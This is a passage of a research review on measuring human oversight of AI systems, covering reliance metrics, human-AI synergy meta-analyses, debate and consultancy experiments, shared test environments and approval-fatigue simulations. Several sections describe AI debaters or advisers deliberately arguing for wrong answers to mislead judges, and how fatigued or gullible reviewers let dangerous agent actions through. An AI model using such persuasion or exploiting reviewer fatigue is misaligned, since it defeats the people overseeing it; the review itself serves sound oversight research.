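The appropriateness view has the advantage of separating people who were persuaded by good advice from those who already agreed with it. But it leaves out the cases that matter most for safety, in which the person and the AI system make the same mistake. Suppose pharmacist A reads each prescription before seeing the AI's entry. For the 10 entries the AI gets wrong, her first reading is right 7 times, and she keeps it 6 times. Her relative self-reliance is 6/7, or 86%, while her catch rate is still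 60%. The 86% leaves out three of the four errors that reach patients, because her first reading was also wrong in those three cases.

Of the 22 studies, 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Lai and colleagues note that this makes people think more deliberately about their decision. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions usually sees the proposed action first, so a study that uses this procedure may overstate how independently that person would decide at work. Most of these measures also assume that each answer is either right or wrong, but Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no single right answer.

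### Whether trust questionnaires predict behavior

Most researchers define trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior, but don't always distinguish the two. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, notes that some researchers call reliance "trust behavior". A reader who sees that a new screen "increased trust" may not know whether people rated their trust higher or checked the automation less.

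The evidence suggests that ratings are a weak substitute for observing behavior. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence did as reliability increased.

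Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They analyzed data from 80 online participants, who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. After participants gave their first answer to each image, an automated aid gave its own, and they could change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

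Average trust did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, participants adopted its answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. Both trends were small, and neither was significant by itself, although the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues suspect that answering before seeing the advice may have affected how participants perceived it.

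Other studies find a positive but modest link. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Their answers accounted for 18% of the variation in behavior. The paper also reports negative correlations within separate explanation conditions, from −0.17 to −0.35, so the overall figure may not describe people who saw the same kind of explanation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust and found that only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly.

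People may also rely on a system they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed doubts about AI's reasoning and mathematics but relied on it heavily. According to the study, they did so because social factors made AI easier to turn to than human experts.

Results also depend on the kind of questionnaire used. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that a person's general tendency to trust doesn't predict reliance, and proposes measuring trust during the task. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question scale that responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it, though people may not act on that intention. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines a widely used trust scale, warns that altering the scale's components can easily undermine its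 validity.

Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly would not measure safety. It could show that a supervisor will accept 90% of outputs, but not whether the incorrect outputs are among the 10% they reject.

### Proposals for a minimum set

Researchers broadly agree that they need common measures, but they propose standardizing different things. Lai and colleagues ask researchers to state what they want to measure, choose a measure that fits, and reuse tested scales, but they don't prescribe a list of measures. They also warn that standard measures can shape what a field tries to improve, so researchers should keep questioning them.

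Raees and Papangelis want standard measures of over-reliance, under-reliance and relative reliance, and want researchers to distinguish these from accuracy, agreement and switching. They also criticize the field for paying more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. Their proposal would show both kinds of mistake pharmacist A makes, but it wouldn't show that one is 20 times as serious as the other.

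Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers announce a scoring rule, use it both to pay participants and to analyze the results, and compare participants' scores with the best attainable score. This accounts for how much different errors matter, but it can reduce a review to one number that depends on the weights chosen for those errors.

They also recommend asking participants how likely each output is to be wrong, and rewarding the answers with a proper scoring rule, under which honest answers earn the best expected score. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. A pharmacist who thinks the chance of an error is 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 if she says so. If she says 0%, she expects 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. Researchers can then use her answer to calculate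 whether she should approve the output, however they weigh missed errors against false alarms. But people who approve an AI system's work don't normally state probabilities, so researchers should also record what participants actually approve.

Gaube and colleagues focus on harm, the outcome most relevant to safety and the hardest to observe in an experiment. They acknowledge that legal requirements for oversight are difficult to turn into testable criteria.

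These proposals are compatible if researchers publish four counts for each participant: wrong outputs caught and missed, and correct outputs accepted and rejected. Readers can use these counts to calculate accuracy, both error rates and d′, and can weight the errors by how serious they consider each kind. Calculating augmentation and synergy also requires the scores of the person alone and the AI system alone, and calculating relative reliance requires each participant's first answers. With the four counts for each pharmacist, a pharmacy could work out that it should prefer pharmacist A if a missed error is more than twice as bad as a needless query, and pharmacist B if it is less than twice as bad.

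## What happens when studies are pooled or repeated

One study can't show how much its result depends on its task, AI system, participants and measure. To find out, researchers can pool many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages over those choices, or run a study again and see what changes.

### One scale for unlike outcomes

One experiment may measure the share of correct diagnoses and another the minutes programmers need to finish a job. Meta-analysts make such results comparable by expressing each difference in standard deviations. A common version is Hedges' g:

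g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation of participants' scores

J corrects standardized effect sizes, which tend to be too large when samples are small. For two separate groups, J = 1 − 3/(4 × df − 1), where df is the total number of participants minus two.

Suppose 20 doctors with an AI system get 80% of diagnoses right, 20 doctors without it get 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The difference is 0.5 standard deviations. Multiplying by the small-sample correction J, which is 0.98 here, gives a Hedges' g of 0.49. Now suppose 20 programmers with AI take 10 minutes, 20 without it take 12, and the standard deviation is 4 minutes. If the sign is reversed because less time is better, g is again 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

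The same benefit can produce different values of g, because g divides the benefit by the standard deviation of scores. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 meta-analysis that some experiments estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from 15. Suppose people average about 75%, their true skill has a standard deviation of 8 points, and AI adds 5 points. With 15 images each, chance raises the standard deviation of scores to about 13.7 points, so g is 0.36. With 500 images each, the standard deviation is about 8.2 points, so g is 0.61.

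To combine the results, meta-analysts usually assume that each experiment has its own true effect. They estimate the average of these true effects and their variance, τ² (tau squared). Heterogeneity, or I², is the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling does not explain:

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical sampling variance)

Because I² is a ratio, a high value doesn't always mean the true effects differ widely. If τ² is 0.03 and the sampling variance is also about 0.03, I² is about 50%. With ten times as many participants in each study, the sampling variance falls to 0.003 and I² rises to 91%, although the true effects vary no more than before. Readers need τ² itself to see how far the next study's result might be from the average.

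### An average that predicts little

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis covered 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference, the synergy effect, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

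I² for synergy was 97.7%. Differences between experiments accounted for 73.8 percentage points of this, and differences between results within the same experiment for 23.9.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average and is much narrower than the range of effects a new study might find. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated τ² at 1.19, so the standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.09. If these effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are positive. Consistent with this estimate, 140 of the 315 effects that measured accuracy in decision tasks (44%) showed synergy. A hospital that read only the average would expect its doctors and AI system to do slightly worse together than the better of the two alone, but the evidence is compatible with a large loss or a large gain.

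Whether people or the AI perform better alone explains part of the variation in synergy, but leaves most of the uncertainty about what the next study will find. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both, with an average synergy of +0.46. When the AI was better alone, average synergy was −0.54. But the 249 effects in this second group still varied widely (I² = 98.1%, τ² = 1.25), and by the same calculation, roughly a third of such settings would show positive synergy.

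The method also slightly underestimates synergy because it compares the team with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI system. When the two are equally good, the higher score is higher only by chance, so the team is compared with a baseline that is too high. With 50 people working alone and an AI system whose score is known exactly, this lowers the synergy estimate by about 0.06, too little to explain the overall loss.

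Only three of the experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the information an AI system used to assess patients. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, the AI classified the images it was more confident about and passed the rest to a person. This combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries people wrote on their own scored 5.8. Three experiments are too few to show when dividing the work helps.

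### The October 2026 update

Vaccaro and colleagues designed AutoAnalysis, an automated meta-analysis, to repeat this work for generative AI. Its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but this figure comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. I² was 92.9% for the first comparison and 93.8% for the second.

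Both averages kept their direction, and their confidence intervals overlap with the earlier ones. Findings about what makes collaboration work were less stable.

| Finding | 2024 analysis | 2026 update | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 | Yes |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | Yes |
| AI helps people more when it is better than they are | +0.74, compared with +0.40 when people are better | Significant difference in the same direction | Yes |
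| Explanations from the AI help people more | No significant difference (+0.62 with, +0.65 without) | Significantly larger gains with explanations | No |
| Crowdworkers gain less than other participants | No significant difference (+0.62 and +0.66) | Significantly smaller gains for crowdworkers | No |

In the 2024 analysis, average synergy rose with publication year, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of progress. The rise did not continue in the update, where the average was −0.35, which suggests that it was temporary or came from the particular mix of experiments.

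The two analyses agree in direction, which is meaningful because their studies used different participants and mostly different kinds of AI. But the same team did both analyses with the same statistical model, so a flaw in the method could affect both. Removing the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments also shrinks the synergy loss from −0.35 to −0.20. People generally do better with AI help, and they often fail to match the better of the human or the AI working alone, but neither finding safely predicts the result for an individual system.

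### What the automated pipeline leaves uncertain

AI agents did most of the work for the update. They screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records, passed 2,403 to full review, and included 420. They also extracted the results from each paper.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each of the three stages (screening, full review and data extraction), which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from another company audit 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full reviews. The mismatches in full review occurred because the auditing model could not access the paper. The audit of data extraction found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

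Samples of 30 are too small to rule out errors that would matter. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, finding no mistakes in 30 papers is compatible with mistakes in up to about 10% of papers, or some 40 of the 420. Missed studies are even harder to detect. If the screening agent wrongly rejected 1% of the 13,092 records it turned down, the analysis would be missing 131 eligible papers. A random sample of 30 screened records would contain about 25 rejections, and the chance that none of those 25 was wrong would be 78%.

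Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the auditing model may also share blind spots with the models it checks, and they recommend larger audits by independent people. The close match with the 2024 results, which people extracted by hand, makes a large error in the averages less likely, but it is weaker evidence for the findings that changed.

### Why better performance may not mean more safety

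The pooled outcomes include speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a gain of 0.53 could come from people who write faster but make as many mistakes as before.

The 2024 analysis also compares AI systems working with a person to the same systems working alone, which shows what the person adds. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems it covers, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a supervisor does. On average, adding the person improved performance by 0.30, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average may be zero. The effect depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Adding a person who was better than the AI raised performance by 2.20, and adding one who was worse lowered it by 0.53.

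Most of these figures treat all mistakes alike, as accuracy did in the pharmacy example, so they don't show that people should be removed wherever the AI is better. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a rare error in reading a medical scan or deciding on bail can be extremely harmful. Researchers doing a meta-analysis can't weight errors by their harm, or calculate the catch rate and false intervention rate, from papers that published only an overall score.

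### Repeating a study with a change

Pooling studies shows that their results differ but seldom shows why, because many features change from one experiment to the next. A repeated study can change fewer things at once. For example, the European team that repeated the hidden-driver experiment confirmed the earlier results, which suggests that those results don't depend on one laboratory or country.

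An attempt to reproduce a result on AI-assisted answers was less successful. In the 2022 exam task, people using a model scored 18 percentage points higher than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues predicted that this advantage would recur in their first experiment, and recruited enough people for an 85% chance of detecting even a small one. People using the model scored 4 points lower than the model alone. Their experiment was a conceptual reproduction, so the original result may still hold in its own setting.

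### Debate: the same stories, different experiments

Experiments on debate come closer to a controlled comparison because several teams drew their questions from QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories used in the 2022 reading task. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

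The first two experiments used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for a right or wrong answer and support it with quotes from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could search the whole story in that time. Quotes helped them, but adding the arguments did not. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers who responded said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

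The writers in that experiment had not responded to each other, which might have made their arguments less useful. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments, kept only the better half of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Even under these conditions, which were more favorable to debate, the arguments again did not help. The judges were right 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 75% with quotes alone, a difference that was not significant.

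*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result after a larger change. The judges saw only short quotes from the story, which the debaters chose to reveal. The judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they wanted, though continuing slightly lowered their score. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, belonged to a university debate team.

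This study compared debate with consultancy rather than with quotes without arguments. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story but found a clear benefit with AI debaters. They generated 16 versions of each argument with GPT-4-Turbo and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

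| Study | Who argued | What the judge could read | Format | Judges | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | Whole story for 90 seconds | One argument per side | 194 crowdworkers | 68% to 72%, by type of question | 72% to 74% with quotes only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | Whole story for up to 5 minutes | Arguments and counter-arguments | 16 selected freelancers | 72% | 75% with quotes only |
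| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Mostly university debaters | Quotes only | Judge asks questions and decides when to stop | Drawn from the same 19 people | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | GPT-4 | Quotes only | As above | As above | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments | Quotes only | Three rounds | 21 selected annotators | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |

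Even the questions differed, although they came from the same collection. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that require more than a sentence or two of the story, while the first experiment used a draft of the collection and its own selection rule. Michael and colleagues warn that their accuracy figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

### What the shared collection makes it possible to work out

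Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped in their experiment and not in earlier ones: judges could ask questions, debates could continue for longer, and the story was hidden. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy with and without questions from the judge, which counts against the first reason. They also varied the number of rounds with language models as judges, and more rounds did not help. The hidden story is therefore the most likely of the three reasons, because a judge who can search the story needs the debaters less.

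The two experiments with hidden stories agree better than their raw scores suggest. Khan and colleagues describe a measure that expresses a score as a share of the distance between an uninformed judge and an expert:

share of gap closed = (score − uninformed score) / (expert score − uninformed score)

Michael and colleagues estimate that an expert could answer about 92.5% of such questions correctly. Their judges usually began with no preference, so their uninformed score would be close to 50%. Debate between people closed 34 of the 42.5 percentage points between those two scores, or 80% of the gap, and consultancy closed 56%. In Khan and colleagues' study, where the uninformed score was 60%, debate closed 86% of the gap and consultancy 55%, assuming the same expert score.

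Even the apparent conflict over AI debaters may be due to chance. Michael and colleagues had 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies. If all these judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of debate would run from about −15 to +11 percentage points, which includes the 10-point benefit that Khan and colleagues found.

There may also be a real difference, because Khan and colleagues' debaters were more persuasive. In both experiments, better arguers made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used hidden stories, supports the finding about debate. It found a small positive link between a model's skill at winning debates and how much its debates helped judges.

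Much of the help judges get may come from the quotes. In the first experiment, crowdworkers did slightly better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments. When Khan and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the model did much better with quotes alone, because free text gave the debater on the wrong side more room to mislead.

The benefit of debate also depends on how often the adviser in the comparison is wrong. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, human advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, a rate chosen to imitate a worst case. Judges caught 60% of these advisers, so they must have accepted about 88% of the right answers to reach an overall accuracy of 74%. If advisers were right 90% of the time and judges behaved the same way, consultancy would score 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, slightly above debate's 84%. Debate's 10-point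 advantage therefore doesn't apply when the adviser is usually honest.

These consultancies also support the earlier point that a model told to argue for a wrong answer may do it badly. Judges caught 87% of the wrong answers that GPT-4 defended, compared with 60% of those that human advisers defended. But they also rejected 26% of the right answers GPT-4 defended, about twice the rate for human advisers.

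### Debate without a hidden text

Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters an advantage that is easy to control, but a more capable AI system's advantage may instead come from knowing more or reasoning better. Later experiments removed the hidden text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weaker language models judged stronger ones on many tasks. When no information was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

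Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each participant judged a single debate. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

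The increase supports debate less than it appears to. The debate group started below 50%, so participants would have improved on average even by picking new answers at random. The percentages are consistent with 92 judgments of debates and 80 of consultancies. With samples of that size, the final score of 57.6% is compatible with guessing, and the 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores is not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant either.

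Results also depend on the judge. In the same study, accuracy after a debate rose from 85% to 90% when GPT-5.2 was the judge. It fell from 85% to 79% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, although this drop was not quite statistically significant.

Another laboratory could test the hidden-story explanation directly, using the 2,944 arguments and supporting quotes released from the first experiment. It could recruit new judges from one pool, let half of them search the story for 90 seconds, and hide it from the others. Within each half, some judges would see the quotes alone and some the quotes with the arguments. If the arguments helped only the judges who couldn't search the story, hiding it would explain much of the disagreement. If they helped neither group, the cause would more likely be the quality of the arguments or the use of consultancy as the comparison.

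## Shared test environments and simulated participants

Researchers could compare the debate experiments because several teams had taken their questions from one collection of stories. A shared test environment goes further by giving different groups the same software or equipment for their own experiments, so a second laboratory doesn't have to rebuild the task. Some researchers also replace the human participant, the hardest part of a study to reproduce, with a recording, an animation, a formula or a language model.

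Three environments for real people show how far shared software makes results comparable.

| Environment | What stays the same | What users change | Have groups compared results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Attribute Task Battery | Four cockpit tasks on one screen | Which tasks run, how often events occur, session length, automation | Reviewers tried, but could not pool the results |
| ASIST rescue task | Team missions in a Minecraft building, with automatic logs | The AI system and, between studies, the mission itself | Yes, for six AI systems that watched the same missions |
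| Overcooked-AI | Rules and scoring of a two-player cooking game | Kitchen layout, AI partner, human players | Usually by rerunning other groups' AI systems in one laboratory |

### A simplified cockpit

NASA developed the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) in the early 1990s as a simulation of cockpit tasks simple enough for people who have never flown. Participants do up to four tasks at once. They respond to warning lights and gauges, hold a drifting target in place with a joystick, retune radios when a message includes their own call sign, and switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The gauge and radio tasks most resemble supervision, because participants must respond to some signals and ignore others.

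Studies using the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of cockpit tasks, became harder to repeat because several groups wrote their own versions. OpenMATB, a free version from 2020, lets researchers define a session in a text file that another laboratory can run unchanged.

Researchers use the task for very different purposes. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), 72 psychology students did all four tasks in a modified OpenMATB, with 10 seconds to correct each light or gauge. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of deciding when software should help, using an older version altered so that the software could take over any task and do it almost perfectly. Automation that hardly ever fails gives participants almost no errors to catch, so this set-up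 can't measure a catch rate.

*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies that compared low with high workload. Only seven described their settings well enough to be repeated, and only four gave the length of the training. "Low" workload ranged from 0.6 to 17.2 events per minute and "high" from 9 to 65, so one laboratory's low setting could be nearly twice as busy as another's high one. A meta-analysis was not possible because there were too few studies and those studies had recorded different things.

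The usual scoring also makes the false alarm rate for lights and gauges depend on how often events occur, because researchers divide wrong responses by the number of events. Suppose a participant presses a key needlessly 6 times in 10 minutes. With 3 events per minute, the rate is 6/30, or 20%. With 23.5 events per minute, the median for high workload, it is 6/235, or 2.6%. The participant seems almost eight times as careful despite making the same number of errors. For the radio task, researchers avoid this problem by dividing wrong responses by the number of messages meant for someone else, which gives a proper false intervention rate.

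A MATB score may also be a poor predictor of performance in other work. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* tested cadets on the OpenMATB tasks, and its title states the result.

### Rescue missions in Minecraft

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) program to develop AI advisers for human teams. The program's researchers built a rescue task in the video game Minecraft. Teams of three searched a damaged building, cleared rubble and treated victims in 15-minute missions, while the software logged every move.

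In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) recorded 64 teams, giving players different partial maps and conflicting instructions about what their numbered markers meant. Six research groups then built AI systems that followed the missions and predicted the final score, which map and marker instructions each player had, and whether a player would enter a marked room. Freeman and colleagues scored all six systems on the same 24 missions, which they had withheld from the developers. No system was consistently the best, and human observers did better than all six on every measure.

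This was a real comparison between groups, with the same missions, questions and scoring. It was possible because any number of AI systems can process the same recording. The comparison with people was weaker because it relied on two or three observers, and they watched video and heard the players talk, while the AI systems mainly used the game's log.

In a later study, the AI systems gave advice during the mission, so each one needed its own teams. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a total of 113 teams. The study divided them among six AI advisers, a human adviser and no adviser, with about 14 teams for each.

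In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations from this study. They sorted the missions into eight patterns of communication and ranked the patterns by average score. They estimated that teams without an adviser would take 8.1 steps to get from the worst pattern to the best, compared with 11.2 for teams advised by the University of Southern California's system and 12.7 for those with a human adviser. They attribute these differences to an uneven distribution of good teams. Without an adviser, 16 of 28 missions fell into the three best patterns, compared with 9 of 28 for the Southern California system.

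But the patterns come from conversations held while the advisers were working, so unhelpful advice could have produced the same imbalance. Chance could also have produced it, because each condition had so few teams.

The reanalysis also finds that the Southern California system improved communication more than any other adviser. After its 80 interventions, teams moved to a better pattern 26 times and to a worse one 16 times. Chance could easily produce that split, and teams that start with a poor pattern have more room to improve. David Pynadath, a co-author of the reanalysis, led the group that built the system.

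All the software for the rescue task except Minecraft is open source, so another laboratory can run the task, but doing so requires strong programmers. Using only the recordings is easier. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025), for example, used the transcripts and left out the data on the AI advisers.

In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), the program then changed the task from rescuing victims to disposing of bombs, and teams communicated by text and in-game signals instead of speech. The study collected 1,160 trials with working AI advisers, and its data and software files are public. But a laboratory can't compare its scores on the bomb task with earlier scores on the rescue task.

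### A shared kitchen

Overcooked-AI, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2019, is a simplified version of a cooking video game. Two players share a small kitchen and score points by delivering soups. One or both can be AI systems. The rules are fixed, and many later papers used the same five kitchen layouts.

Researchers who develop a new AI partner often retrain earlier ones and test them all with newly recruited players. This makes the comparison fair within one laboratory, but scores from two laboratories may still not match because their players differ.

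The Berkeley team also trained a model to imitate human players, using recordings of their games, and had it stand in for a human partner. AI systems that had practiced only with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners, because they had learned to play with partners that behaved as they did.

None of the three environments comes with a standard set of AI errors for a person to catch. Laboratories could add one to OpenMATB fairly easily by scripting the automation to ignore certain gauge failures and publishing the script. Studies using the script would then share the same task, AI system and measure, and differ only in their participants.

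### Recorded and animated people

A recording also keeps the person constant. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded a person correcting a simulated robot arm's mistakes, such as dropping a mug. They let one fixed version of the robot's control model fail, saved the exact state of the simulation, and marked the interval in which each failure began. The software then chose ten moments within each interval, and an operator took over from each one.

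One operator made all 2,823 attempts in 14 hours of active control, and 2,400 of them ended in an accepted recovery. Li and colleagues used most of these recoveries as training data, then restarted the robot from 384 other failures to test whether it could recover alone. On the three easier levels of the task, the robot recovered 51.9% of the time after training on the operator's recoveries and 22.5% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But its success rate from normal starting positions fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because it had learned slower movements.

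Another laboratory can start its own training method from the same 384 failures, so any difference in the results can't come from using a different operator. But the software decided when the operator took over, so the recordings can't be used to measure catch rate or take-over time. They also can't be used to measure how much people differ, because they all come from one operator.

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses animated people instead. In 13 simulated tasks, a figure instructs a robot arm with gestures, works alongside it or gets in its way. Disruptive figures follow the same schedule for every robot. The best robot completed 53% of the tasks with an instructor and 50% of those with a collaborator. No robot completed more than 10% of the tasks in which the figure got in the way.

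These results describe the robots rather than how people respond to them, because a simulated person on a fixed schedule can't notice that the robot is about to make a mistake, or become careless after it has worked well for an hour. The simulated people may also be too orderly, since the researchers' checks rejected movement sequences in which hands or bodies did not go where the script required. Only 786 of 2,000 generated sequences passed. The paper warns against treating HRIBench as a real-world safety evaluation. A different benchmark from 2025 has the same name, so readers need to check which one a score refers to.

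### Synthetic experts and a tired reviewer

In research on learning to defer, a model decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Training the model to choose which cases to pass on requires data on how well the person would do on each, and collecting thousands of expert decisions is expensive. Researchers therefore often use a simpler stand-in called a synthetic expert, a program whose error rates they choose. For example, it may always be right about some categories and answer at random on the others.

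*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes two methods that make more realistic assumptions about experts. DeCCaF limits how many cases each expert can take but keeps their error rates constant. FALCON lets performance decline with fatigue. The results of either method apply to real experts only if those experts make mistakes in the assumed pattern.

Turan's own study of approval fatigue, from June 2026, shows how much can depend on that assumption. The question was how many of an AI agent's actions a guard program should send to a human reviewer. Turan labeled each of the 125 actions in the data set, such as deleting files or deploying code, as safe, needing approval, or requiring a block. A language model gave the ambiguous actions a risk score, and the guard sent every action that scored above a threshold to the reviewer.

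No person reviewed anything. The reviewer is a formula for the chance of stopping a dangerous action after ℓ reviews:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity (C) of 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th. In this simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. Turan concludes that more oversight can make a system less safe.

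Most of the 57% follows from the formula. If the reviewer sees all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, the reviewer misses none of the dangerous ones in the first 25 reviews, an average of 41% in the next 40, and 80% in the last 60. The overall miss rate is (40 × 41% + 60 × 80%)/125, or about 52%. If reliability fell by 0.2 points per review instead of 2, the same calculation would give 8%. Nobody measured the 2-point figure. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed formula, and calls for a study with people to measure how reviewers tire.

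The study also used language models to test whether reviewers agree on what is risky. Three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labeled the 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of this disagreement was built in because the instructions gave the reviewers different attitudes to risk, so the result doesn't show how much real reviewers would disagree.

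### A benchmark for supervising more capable AI

Language models also replace human judges in research on scalable oversight, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Model judges make it inexpensive to compare many supervision methods, but researchers still need a score that means the same thing for each method.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the debate experiments lack such a score, so their results don't generalize to other methods. Those experiments measured how often the judge was right. A judge who simply believes whatever the AI system says will be right as often as the AI, which was over 90% of the time for one model the paper tested on school mathematics. By that measure, having no supervision would beat most methods.

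They propose to measure how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the AI system has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that one in a separate run. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

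The agent score difference doesn't depend on how often the AI adviser lies. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to the right answer when a single adviser argues for it, and 0.7 to the wrong answer when the adviser argues for that. The agent score difference is 0.25 however often the adviser lies. The judge's average probability for the right answer is 0.60 if the adviser lies half the time but 0.84 if it lies 10% of the time, even though the judge is equally gullible in both cases.

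Logarithms become infinite when a probability is zero, so Sudhir and colleagues calculated their published results from squared errors instead. For two possible answers, their formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), which ranges from −2 to +2. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the formula gives twice the difference between the catch rate and the false intervention rate.

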